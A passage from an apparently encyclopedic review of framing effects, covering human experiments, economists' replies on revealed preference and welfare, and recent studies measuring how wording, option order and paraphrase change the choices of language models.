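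In the second experiment, participants rated minced beef described as 85% lean and as 15% fat, and 45% gave the two descriptions different ratings. When the researchers put the descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, 15% of all participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. All participants then rated how reasonable it was to treat the descriptions differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had originally violated invariance by giving different ratings averaged 6.4, and the others averaged 3.3. After everyone had read arguments for both sides, the averages rose to 6.6 and 4.4.

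The third experiment used a slightly modified disease problem. The sure programme was the choice of 71% of people under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording, and about 20% changed their own answer. On a scale from −3 to 3, those who changed rated doing so 1.3, or mildly reasonable, while the rest rated it 0.1, close to neutral. The argument against invariance this time was that a complex problem can be seen from several perspectives, and again the arguments had almost no effect.

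These results undermine the claim that people generally wish they had been consistent, but the results are preliminary. The researchers wrote the arguments themselves, and another wording might have persuaded more people. For the third experiment, they report results only for the 53% of participants who correctly answered a difficult question about the arguments. People may also call their answers reasonable simply because they have just given them.

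Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took a more favourable view of the standard axioms. They paid people to report which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider when a choice conflicted with a rule they had selected. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. 60% of participants selected all six axioms, and 64.5% selected none of the six control rules, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had included to identify people willing to endorse anything.

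Their experiment is better designed for finding out what people want, because the answers had consequences and people had to deal with specific conflicts. But they tested axioms about choices between lotteries, such as independence, and did not test description invariance. Someone who wants to obey independence may still think she can learn something from a doctor's choice of words.

The procedure may also have influenced whether people called an inconsistency a mistake. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced the axioms in abstract terms and asked people to endorse them before showing them their own inconsistent choices. An abstract rule is easy to agree with, and people who have just agreed with one may feel bound by it. McKenzie and his colleagues began with the choices, which people may have wanted to defend. If the order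 of the questions can change these judgments, they are also subject to framing. A fairer test of invariance would use Nielsen and Rehbeck's incentives, vary the order, and ask separately about cases where the wording could carry information and cases where it could not.

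## Economists' replies and what choices still reveal about preference

Economists can keep the standard model, even when descriptions affect choices, by changing what counts as an option. For instance, they could treat missing a discount and paying a surcharge at a petrol station as different goods. Other economists accept that the options are the same but expect experience or competition to remove the effect of the description, or reply that behavioural models are no more realistic than their own.

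### Making the wording part of the option

The philosopher John Broome examined this kind of redefinition in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing a mountain seems cowardly. These preferences form a circle, which disappears if we split staying at home into two outcomes, one where Maurice has turned down Rome and one where he has turned down the mountains. He then ranks the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second.

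The split is reasonable in Maurice's case, but if theorists may always split outcomes, transitivity rules nothing out. The same happens at the petrol station, where a driver can pay cash, pay by card or drive on under either sign, which makes nine possible pairs of choices. If the options are the same under both signs, the theory allows only the three pairs in which she does the same thing both times, but it allows all nine if each sign creates three new options.

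Broome's solution was to treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This stops theorists from inventing outcomes freely, but the axioms provide no way to judge which differences are good reasons for a preference. The philosopher Hadrien Mamou replies to Broome in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* that the standard theory assumes the problem has already been described in a way that captures everything relevant to the person. That is a fair description of the theory, but it also means we can't use the theory to decide whether the word "surcharge" is relevant.

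In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the middle-sized piece of cake when there are three, but takes the small one when only the middle-sized and small pieces are left. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If we describe each piece together with what remains for the other guest, the two plates have no option in common and the violation disappears, but only because the condition no longer applies.

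We could instead describe the pieces as largest, second-largest and smallest. Baccelli and Mongin treat this redescription as equally empty, but it gives the two plates options in common, and the guest takes the second-largest piece from both. We can also use it to predict what she will take from a plate of ten. An economist who counts the surcharge as part of the good could make a similar prediction, for example that the driver will also avoid surcharges at hotels and airports. The redefinition would then be a theory that could turn out to be false.

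Redefining outcomes can also make sense of the Allais paradox. In Allais's own version, a person chooses between a certain 100 million francs and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Suppose that getting nothing is worth 0 to her, 100 million is worth 1 and 500 million is worth 1.3. To maximise her expected utility, she should take the riskier option both times, since 1.02 is more than 1 and 0.13 is more than 0.11. But if getting nothing after turning down a certain 100 million is a separate outcome worth −3, the first gamble is worth only 0.99. She then maximises her expected utility by taking the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second.

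Baccelli and Mongin develop such a redescription using established theories of regret and disappointment, and conclude that it can either preserve the independence condition or reproduce the paradox, but not both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function. He concedes that defining utility over material goods alone and revising the rule may be more convenient for some applications.

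### Why choices alone are not enough

Redefining the options also makes it harder to judge whether people are better off. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) imagines someone who shares a prize equally with a partner because keeping it all would make him feel guilty. He might be happier still if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he wouldn't feel guilty. No choice could reveal this, because he is responsible for the result whenever he chooses. When his well-being depends on the circumstances of the choice as well as on what he gets, we can't infer from his choices which circumstances are better for him.

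Gul and Pesendorfer, who circulated *The Case for Mindless Economics* in 2005, would not see this as a defect, because they hold that economists need only data on choices. Rubinstein and Salant reply that economists who make claims about welfare have people's real preferences in mind. They describe a person who, because of a flaw in how he makes decisions, always picks the option that makes him least happy. His choices are consistent and a ranking explains them all, but using that ranking to judge his well-being would be absurd.

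They also point out that choices never reveal some preferences. Suppose two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both like matching on *a* best, matching on *b* second best, and failing to match least. If both play *b*, neither gains by switching alone. Economists call this outcome inefficient because both players would prefer to match on *a*. But neither player ever chooses between the two matches, because neither controls the other's move.

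Choices can still reveal a lot if economists don't assume that every choice expresses a ranking. Suppose a traveller first rejects any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another on the list, and then picks her favourite from the rest. She chooses hotel C over hotel A, but switches to A when hotel B is added to the list, because B is cheaper than C and has more stars. No ranking fits both choices. But an observer who knows the general form of her method can infer that B eliminated C, and can predict that she will never choose C when B is available.

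### Experience and arbitrage

Most framing experiments use one-off questions, so people have no chance to learn from their mistakes. For a study published in 2003, the economist John List went to a sports-card show to study people who trade regularly. He gave each participant one of two pieces of sports memorabilia at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item makes no difference, about half of the participants should swap, whichever piece is more popular. For instance, if 70% prefer the first piece, 30% of the people who received it will swap, and 70% of those who received the second will.

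Professional dealers swapped nearly half the time. Ordinary visitors swapped less than a quarter of the time, although those who traded often behaved much like the dealers. People who part with their possessions easily may be more likely to become dealers, so this comparison doesn't show that trading changes people. List later randomly assigned some people to get trading experience and found that it made them less reluctant to swap, which supports the view that people learn from trading.

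His experiments tested the endowment effect and did not vary the wording. The closest comparable test of wording is the conference fee study, where the label seemed to affect PhD students but not senior economists. Expertise did not protect the physicians or the philosophers from the effects of wording, perhaps because they get less useful feedback. A dealer who overvalues her stock sees customers walk away, but a physician never finds out what a patient would have chosen under the other wording.

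Even if most people respond to wording, a few who don't might be enough to correct prices. Suppose the same stream of income sells for $100 under one description and $104 under another. A trader can buy the cheaper version, borrow and sell the more expensive one, and make $4 when the prices meet. If enough traders do this, they push the prices together.

For this to work, traders must be able to borrow the more expensive asset, the two assets must be close substitutes, and the costs must be less than 4 dollars. Traders must also be able to wait. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1997 that most of them invest other people's money. If the more expensive asset rises to 110 dollars before it falls, the trader shows a loss of 6 dollars, and her investors may withdraw their money just when the trade offers the most profit.

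Most choices in framing experiments don't meet even the first condition. Nobody can make money by betting against a patient who picks radiation because of the wording. A petrol station that finds the more profitable sign has no reason to replace it, and its competitors may copy it. The arbitrage argument therefore supports the standard model for some financial prices, but only weakly for consumers, patients and voters.

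### Whether behavioural models are more realistic

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions. On this view, it is enough that people behave as if they were maximising utility. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) object that behavioural economists claim to be more realistic but rely on the same as-if argument. They argue that very few people would defend prospect theory's weighted sums as a description of how anyone thinks.

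Berg and Gigerenzer see prospect theory as the latest stage in a long "repair program". When people refused to pay large sums for a gamble with an infinite average payoff, Daniel Bernoulli transformed the outcomes but still averaged them. After the Allais paradox contradicted expected utility theory, Kahneman and Tversky kept the averaging and transformed the probabilities as well.

Berg and Gigerenzer make the same complaint about two other models. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained generosity by adding terms to the utility function for having more or less than other people. David Laibson explained impatience by adding a number that reduces the weight of everything after the present. An extra number can only improve a model's fit to existing data, so a better fit is poor evidence that the model is right. Berg and Gigerenzer cite Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked's complaint that Fehr and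 Schmidt used different numbers for different experiments. A proper test would fix the numbers first and then predict new data.

The criticism is fair for prospect theory's formula, but Berg and Gigerenzer's account of the theory leaves out editing, which describes how people represent a problem. Some of the other research, including the experiments with mugs and mazes, also tested mental processes directly.

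If people's choices change with the wording of their options, the standard model still fails Friedman's own test of accurate prediction, even if every rival model is unrealistic. Berg and Gigerenzer don't want to return to the standard model. They would like economists to study how successful people actually decide.

They also argue that behavioural economics has produced almost no evidence that people who break the standard axioms earn less, live shorter lives or are less happy. Some mistakes clearly cost money. Students who treated two decisions separately, for example, gave up 10 dollars. But for most framing effects, economists need a way to tell which of the two choices is better for the person before they can measure any loss.

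### Choices that no frame reverses

Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel proposed relying only on the choices that don't conflict. In the notation of extended choice functions, *x* beats *y* if

*c*(*A*, *f*) ≠ *y* for every menu *A* that contains both *x* and *y*, and every frame *f*.

That is, the person never chooses *y* when she could have *x*. Suppose our driver pays by card under one sign and in cash under the other, but never drives on when she can buy petrol. The relation ranks both cash and card above driving on, but it doesn't rank them against each other, because her choices between them conflict.

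Conflicts can also arise without a change of frame. Bernheim gives this example:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a* |
| *b*, *c* | *b* |
| *a*, *c* | *c* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* |

The person never chooses *b* when *a* is available, so *a* beats *b*. Likewise, *b* beats *c*. But she chooses *c* when offered only *a* and *c*, and *a* from the full menu, so *a* and *c* are unranked. The relation is therefore not transitive, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that it never contains a cycle, so a planner who follows it can always find at least one option in a finite menu that no other option beats.

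Bernheim argues that a weaker relation would ignore some choices that never conflict, while a stronger one would sometimes imply that a person could have done better than the option she chose. His relation never implies this, which respects people's freedom but makes it little use against framing effects. If a patient chooses surgery under one wording and radiation under the other, the relation gives no basis for calling either choice a mistake.

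To get a more definite answer, the analyst can exclude some choices as mistakes. Bernheim would require evidence for this, preferably that the person misunderstood the facts, and not just that another choice looks more sensible. Someone who plans to save next month and then spends the money may have given in to temptation, or may have been too detached when she made the plan.

The analyst must also decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim suggests treating a feature as part of the option if it would stay the same when someone else made the choice, and as part of the frame otherwise. A car's colour is part of the option because a red car is still red if a planner picks it. Hunger at the time of eating is part of the option too, but hunger at the time of ordering is part of the frame. By this test the petrol sign is a frame, unless the driver would still resent having paid a surcharge after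 driving away.

### When choosing changes the frame

Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, argue that this approach can give the wrong answer when people's actions affect the frame. They use the word more broadly than most, to include moods, aspirations and even health. In one of their examples, a person decides whether to smoke:

| | In good health | In poor health |
|---|---|---|
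| Not smoking | 1 | −1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 0 |

Smoking raises a person's welfare by 1, whatever her health. But smoking leads to poor health and not smoking leads to good health, so in the long run her welfare is 0 if she smokes and 1 if she doesn't. If she takes her health as given, she always smokes and ends up with 0. Because she never chooses not to smoke, Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks smoking above not smoking, the reverse of what is good for her.

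Changing the frame wouldn't help her, because she would smoke in either state of health. She needs to take into account how smoking affects her health. If she does this with probability α, smoking in good health is worth 2(1 − α) to her on average and not smoking is worth 1, so she gives up smoking once α is above one half. Dalton and Ghosal therefore favour policies that help people foresee how their actions will change them.

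Frames can matter more in other cases. A person with low aspirations might get a payoff of 1 from keeping her present life and 0 from trying to change it, while with high aspirations she would get 0 from keeping it and 2 from changing it. If trying raises her aspirations, she could settle into either life, and a push towards change would make her better off.

Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, show that some patterns of choice suggest a person is neglecting the effects of her actions. The smoker's choices are entirely consistent, so they don't suggest this. To know that she is making a mistake, an observer must know how smoking affects her health and how much she cares about it. Dalton and Ghosal acknowledge that choices don't reveal such effects. Their criticism also applies less directly to wording, since a patient's choice of surgery doesn't change the sentence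 she read.

### Learning from people who ignore the frame

Applying Bernheim and Rangel's relation requires knowing what the same person would choose under different frames, but most data record each person's choice under only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, showed how to work with such data. Suppose 40% of a company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the default never makes anyone choose the opposite option, 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and the other 25% follow the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, about 53% (40/75) prefer to share their data.

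The calculation assumes that the default does not change what people want and that the two groups of customers are alike. Goldin and Reck also assume that anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option. This assumption fails for the smoker, who makes the same mistake in every frame, and it would fail for an employee who always refuses to join a pension scheme because she is impatient.

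The method also works for the disease problem, where the change in wording cut the share of students choosing the sure programme from 72% to 22%. If that change never moved anyone from the gamble to the sure programme, 22% would choose the sure programme under both wordings, 28% would choose the gamble under both, and half would switch. Of those who don't switch, 44% prefer the sure programme. The share of all students who prefer it could be anywhere from 22% to 72%, depending on what the other half prefer.

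Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American firm that began to enrol new employees in its pension scheme automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of new employees joined. Afterwards, 85.9% did. So 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either policy, and 77.7% of those prefer to join. Estimates for the whole workforce depend on what else one is willing to assume:

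| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| The default may push people in either direction | At least 35% |
| The default pushes people in one direction only | 49% to 86% |
| Also, employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences on average, whether or not they follow the default | 75% |
| Alternatively, among similar employees, those with less at stake follow the default | 69% |

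The data don't show which of the last two assumptions is right. Groups of employees who chose more consistently also tended to be keener on joining, so it would be a mistake to assume that inconsistent employees have the same preferences as consistent ones.

A researcher can learn more by changing how strongly people respond to the frame without changing what they want, for example by giving them more time. Suppose that with more time, 45% of the company's customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 50% when they have to opt out. Then 95% are consistent instead of 75%, and 45% always agree instead of 40%. Of the 20% who became consistent, only a quarter want to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were already consistent.

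This assumes that people who follow the frame have a preference that the frame conceals. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the common practice of treating departures from the standard theory as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences behind them. If someone's preferences are incomplete, there may be no underlying preference to reconstruct.

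Goldin and Reck accept that some economists will want to count only the people who choose the same way however the options are described. They mention a referendum whose result depends on the wording of the question. Suppose the proposal needs two-thirds of the vote, and 55% vote yes under one wording and 75% under the other. If half the voters see each wording, the proposal gets 65% and fails. But among voters unaffected by the wording, 55 out of 80, or about 69%, support it, which would be enough to pass.

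## Framing effects measured in language models

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities it calculates from all the text so far. To make it choose, a researcher describes the options in a prompt, labels them A and B, and asks for one letter. The model has only this description, whereas a person can sometimes inspect the options themselves. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported a framing effect in GPT-3, an early model, on classic textbook problems. Later studies have tested many more models, with very different results.

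### Telling a framing effect from noise

The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. At 0 the model almost always takes the most probable next piece of text, and at 1 it picks each possible piece as often as its probability implies. Suppose a model picks option A half the time under any wording. If a researcher runs each of two wordings ten times, the two counts of A will differ by at least two about half the time. Researchers therefore run each prompt repeatedly and compare how often the model picks each option under each wording.

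Most human framing experiments gave each wording to a different group of people. Researchers can give both wordings to the same model, because each run starts without memory of the others. A large difference in its choices between the two wordings is therefore direct evidence that a single chooser is inconsistent.

Repeating the same prompt shows how often a model's choice changes by chance, but the model might also react to wording changes that have nothing to do with gains and losses, such as a synonym or a different word order. Researchers can measure this sensitivity with a paraphrase baseline, rewording the problem without changing its emphasis and counting how often the choice changes. If switching between gain and loss wording changes the choice no more often than paraphrasing does, there is no evidence of an effect specific to gains and losses. The model would still violate description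 invariance, since a paraphrase shouldn't change its choice either.

The order of the options also affects the choices models make. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between pairs of items and found that the choice depended on the listing order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 and 66% for Qwen2.5. If a researcher always listed the safe option first, a model's preference for the first item would look like caution.

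### Saved or lost

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) follows the human experiments most closely. In its four scenarios, a disease threatens 600 people, a reserve fund could lose 600,000 dollars, a storm threatens 600 pieces of equipment, and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option saves a third of what is at risk, and the risky option saves either everything or nothing. Each scenario has a gain version and a loss version, and the safe option appears in a random position.

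Six models made 11,519 choices. In some runs they answered straight away. In others they could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards, which compared the options on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points, leaving out the paraphrases:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
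|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, GPT-4.1 took the safe option every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. All six gaps are larger than the 22 points in the 1999 meta-analysis of human studies, although the meta-analysis compares different people and these gaps compare repeated runs of one model. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, but the students always saw the gain scenarios first and saw each topic under only one wording. The students' 19-point gap in decisions made after opening at most one card therefore combines the effects of wording, order and topic.

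The cards reduced the gap in 17 of the 18 comparisons with the no-card runs. But the models may have remained just as sensitive to the wording, because the added facts could have reduced the gap on their own. Most of these facts counted against the gamble: its results came later or at an uncertain time, it had extra side effects, and its failure did more widespread damage. Models that could open three or four cards read the one about the worst case at least 90% of the time, so those inclined to gamble under loss wording usually saw reasons not to.

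The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a model could see both wordings before choosing, and they added a step to the prompts in which the model picked its cards. This step was the same whether the limit was two cards or four. When the limit rose from two to four, the gap shrank in four models but grew in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini. In loss-worded runs, GPT-4o-mini took the safe option 60% of the time with two cards but only 34% with four, although the facts favoured that option.

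For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from one prompt, the disease outbreak described by its deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. As in the original disease problem, one version of the outbreak prompt states only how many people live and the other only how many die. The deaths version may have produced the gap because it resembles that problem, which may have been in both models' training data, or because it is the only prompt that mentions deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test either explanation.

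Small changes in phrasing also mattered. The researchers wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across versions, depending on the model. Testing only one version could therefore have produced seriously misleading results for some models. All six models answered without extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off in Gemini.

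### Gambles with a better answer

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested whether reasoning makes a difference. They compared reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, with conversational models, which mainly reply directly. Their 20 models included six intermediate training stages of one family, and 360 Americans answered the same problems. Everything rested on three pairs of gambles:

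| Option A | Option B | Average result of A | Average result of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 dollars | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the loss version, every win became a loss of the same size. Someone who cares only about the average result should prefer an 80% chance of winning 5,000 dollars to a certain win of 3,500, but prefer a certain loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly followed this rule. The correlation between their choices and the rule was 0.86 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing and that conversational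 models are highly sensitive to it.

Winning 5,000 dollars and losing 5,000 dollars are different outcomes, so comparing choices between them does not test description invariance. The consistency measure is also flawed. For each pair, it compares the share choosing the gamble (A) among gains with the share choosing the certain option (B) among losses, and counts a small difference as consistent. A person who takes the certain 3,500 when it is a gain and gambles when it is a loss, as prospect theory predicts, never chooses A among gains or B among losses, so she gets a perfect score for consistency.

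A group that splits evenly on both versions also gets a perfect score. This may explain why people, to the researchers' surprise, appeared less sensitive to framing than the conversational models. When the researchers fitted a version of prospect theory to people's choices between described gambles, it represented choices among losses as almost random.

Changing the order of the two options is a better test because it leaves the gambles themselves unchanged. It hardly affected the reasoning models' choices but often affected those of the conversational models. This supports the division between the two types, though it is evidence about order rather than about gains and losses.

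Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open model released at different stages of training. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, and the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. They found the same contrast in Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. Training in mathematical reasoning therefore seems to matter, but the trained versions may also work through more steps before they answer, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

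Just asking for some mathematics didn't have the same effect. Most conversational models moved closer to choosing the option with the better average when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them away again. The prompt asked for a letter plus an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards, and the experiment didn't vary the order.

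The same study replaced stated probabilities with lists of past results. Conversational models then chose quite differently, while the leading reasoning models' choices changed much less. The change of format also changes the information, as it does for people who learn odds by pressing buttons, because a list of 20 results has a 12% chance of leaving out a prize that comes up one time in ten.

In all three pairs, one option has the better average, so a model that calculates the averages can use them to choose. In the disease problem, the averages are equal, so a reasoning model could calculate them correctly and still have to choose between certainty and a gamble. These results don't rule out that the wording would then determine its choice.

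### Advice without a better answer

Advice often leaves a similar gap, because the adviser doesn't know how much the person would mind a bad result. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of her $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and another a 40% chance that it will not. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

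Across four levels of probability, the gain and loss wordings led to different answers in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. The answer switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. In 1,301 cases, the model was uncertain under the gain wording and said no under the loss wording. In another 681, it went from yes to uncertain. These two shifts make up 92% of all the changes, so when the loss wording changed the advice, it usually moved it one step towards refusal.

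To measure chance variation, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test with three models and 32 scenarios. They reworded the prompts to sound more like conversation and ran each one three times. Two runs of the same wording gave different answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for runs of opposite wordings. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the effect. But the study didn't compare two different gain wordings with each other, so it has no baseline for how often ordinary rewording changes the answer.

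Another difficulty is that the user's choice of words can leak information. Someone who writes that a plan has an 80% chance of not working may be more worried than someone who writes that it has a 20% chance of working, which could justify more cautious advice. The prompts gave the models little other evidence of the person's attitude to risk. If a test attributed the figure to a source with no stake in the decision, such as a table of past results, the wording would be weaker evidence of what the person feels.

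The division between reasoning and conversational models was also less clear in these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which nearly always chose the better average in Ge's gambles, changed its advice in 32.6% of cases. GPT-5, another reasoning model, did so in 33.4%, slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini at 29.2%. GPT-4o-mini was the least stable, at 63.3%.

### A vote described in two ways

When the outcome depends on other people, wording can influence what a model expects them to do. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote for A or B in an imaginary emergency. In the first prompt, everyone who votes A survives, and B voters die if fewer than half choose B. In the second, B voters die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs under the first wording and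 68.8% under the second.

The prompts don't quite match if the vote is tied. B voters survive a tie under the first wording, because half is not less than half, while the second wording doesn't cover ties. With all of humanity voting, a tie is so unlikely that it can hardly explain a difference of 64.5 percentage points.

Other differences are more important:

- Only the first prompt tells the model that every living human must vote. Under the second, some people might abstain, and then neither side might get more than half.
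- The first prompt guarantees that A voters survive, which a reader of the second has to infer.
- The second prompt promises that everyone survives if B wins, which a reader of the first has to infer.

Each prompt thus describes the appeal of one option and leaves the appeal of the other implicit. A careful reader can easily infer what is missing, and so should reach the same view of the game from either prompt. But the experiment measures the effect of omission as well as emphasis.

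Wang and Zhang call the second wording cooperative, but everyone also survives if everyone votes A, and a vote for B helps only other people who vote B. Voting B makes sense for a model that predicts many others will vote B, and a prompt that mentions universal survival may make it predict more B votes. The name "Community Game" seems to have similarly raised human players' expectations that others would cooperate. The experiment recorded votes but no predictions about other voters, so it can't show whether the wording changed the model's predictions or its concern for others.

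The large number of runs also adds less evidence than it seems to. Each model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.1, so the runs are nearly identical, and there were no paraphrases of the prompts. The results across different models are better evidence. The share choosing B rose from 0% to 100% in three Mistral models and from 0% to 85% in seven Llama models. In three DeepSeek models it rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance.

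Wang and Zhang also compared runs with visible reasoning to runs without it. Without visible reasoning, the share choosing B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% when the wording changed, or 76 points. With it, the share rose from 0.3% to 25.4%, or 25 points. Reasoning wasn't assigned at random, so the two groups may contain different models. If the comparison is sound, reasoning greatly reduces the effect of the wording but doesn't remove it.

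### Retellings that may change the facts

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite whole scenarios or options, whereas the other experiments changed a sentence or two. They started with 24,070 dilemmas about morality, medical priorities, court cases and conflicting personal duties. One kind of rewrite emphasised particular values, another put one option's consequences in the near future and the other's further away, and a third made one option more vivid.

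Their summary reports an average flip rate of 28.6%, meaning that the model's decision changed in that share of cases. In the detailed results, this is the figure for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The figures for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are 21.9% and 32.3%. A flip rate also includes changes that any rewording would cause, so the researchers measured how often plain paraphrases changed the decision. The table gives that baseline in brackets:

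| Kind of retelling | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Near or distant consequences | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid description | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid descriptions changed decisions no more often than plain paraphrases did. Compared with plain paraphrases, changes in timing raised the rate of changed decisions by 7 to 18 percentage points, and an emphasis on values raised it by 15 to 26. Roughly half of the decisions that change after a description emphasizing values might therefore have changed after any rewording.

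Even the comparison with paraphrases may exaggerate the effect. Hwang and colleagues first found out which option a model preferred and then wrote the retelling to favour the other, whereas a paraphrase favours neither. The flip rates show how easily someone who knows a model's preference can overturn it. That is reasonable to measure, but the rates would probably be lower if the retelling favoured an option chosen at random.

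The value-laden retellings had the largest effect, and they are also the least likely to preserve the facts. In the researchers' example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator needs to know whether a post is harmful to decide whether to remove it. Few people would call her inconsistent if she removed the unsafe post and kept the contested idea, because the two descriptions give her different information.

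The changes in timing raise a similar doubt. If one option's description refers to this week and the other's to months from now, a reader may reasonably conclude that the first works sooner. Hwang and colleagues had another language model check that the retellings kept the facts. Its average scores were between 4.44 and 4.96, and its ratings agreed fairly well with people's. High averages don't remove the doubt about the moderation example, though, because a checker could approve both phrases as descriptions of the same post even though a decision-maker who sees only one phrase would learn something different depending on which it was.

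### Agents that shop

A shopping agent is a language model that browses products and buys one on a person's behalf. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' position, price, ratings and labels, so they could measure how each one affected the agent's purchases.

Position considerably affected the agents' choices. They favoured products in the top row, but which columns they favoured varied by model. They were also less likely to buy a product with a "sponsored" label and more likely to buy one that the shop endorsed. When another AI system made small changes to a seller's product description, the product could gain a substantial share of sales.

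Of these results, only the effect of position is clearly a framing effect, because the experimenters had shuffled the products. Even so, an agent may have learned from real shops that better products tend to come first. The other changes can give the agent relevant information. An endorsement may be good evidence of quality, a "sponsored" label is a reason for suspicion, and a rewritten description may mention a feature that the original left out. The petrol station's two signs would test a shopping agent more strictly, because only the label changes.

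### Model, task and wording

The best evidence on whether the type of model matters comes from comparisons that use the same prompts. In Ge's experiment, versions of the same open model behaved differently after different training. In the voting experiment, runs with visible reasoning showed a much smaller gap, but in the advice experiment, the two leading reasoning models were no more stable than several of the others. Reasoning seems to help most when a calculation or a careful reading of the rules can settle the choice.

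The answer format accounts for much of the apparent conflict over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ge's gambles required a choice between A and B, while Zhang and colleagues also allowed "uncertain". If we count only changes between yes and no, Gemini's rate of changed answers falls from 32.6% to 0.2%. The loss wording often moved its answer to or from "uncertain", but almost never reversed its recommendation. We can't tell from these data how it would have answered if it had been forced to choose yes or no.

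The exact wording affects results even for a single model on a single task. GPT-4o-mini's gap between saved and lost wording varied by 35 to 48 points across the three versions of the scenarios when it could read cards. In the advice experiment, the average for three models fell only slightly, from 36.8% to 34.2%, when the prompts became conversational. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure fell to 14.1%, less than half its figure for the full set of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 22.8% to 32.0%. The conversational test used fewer scenarios, which could explain part of these changes.

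None of these studies includes the experiment that would best separate these influences. It would give reasoning models a choice between options with equal average outcomes, state both the number saved and the number lost in every version, and include ordinary paraphrases for comparison. It would also need to test newer models, since none of the studies reports results for a named model released after mid-2026.

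## Models of rational choice for AI agents

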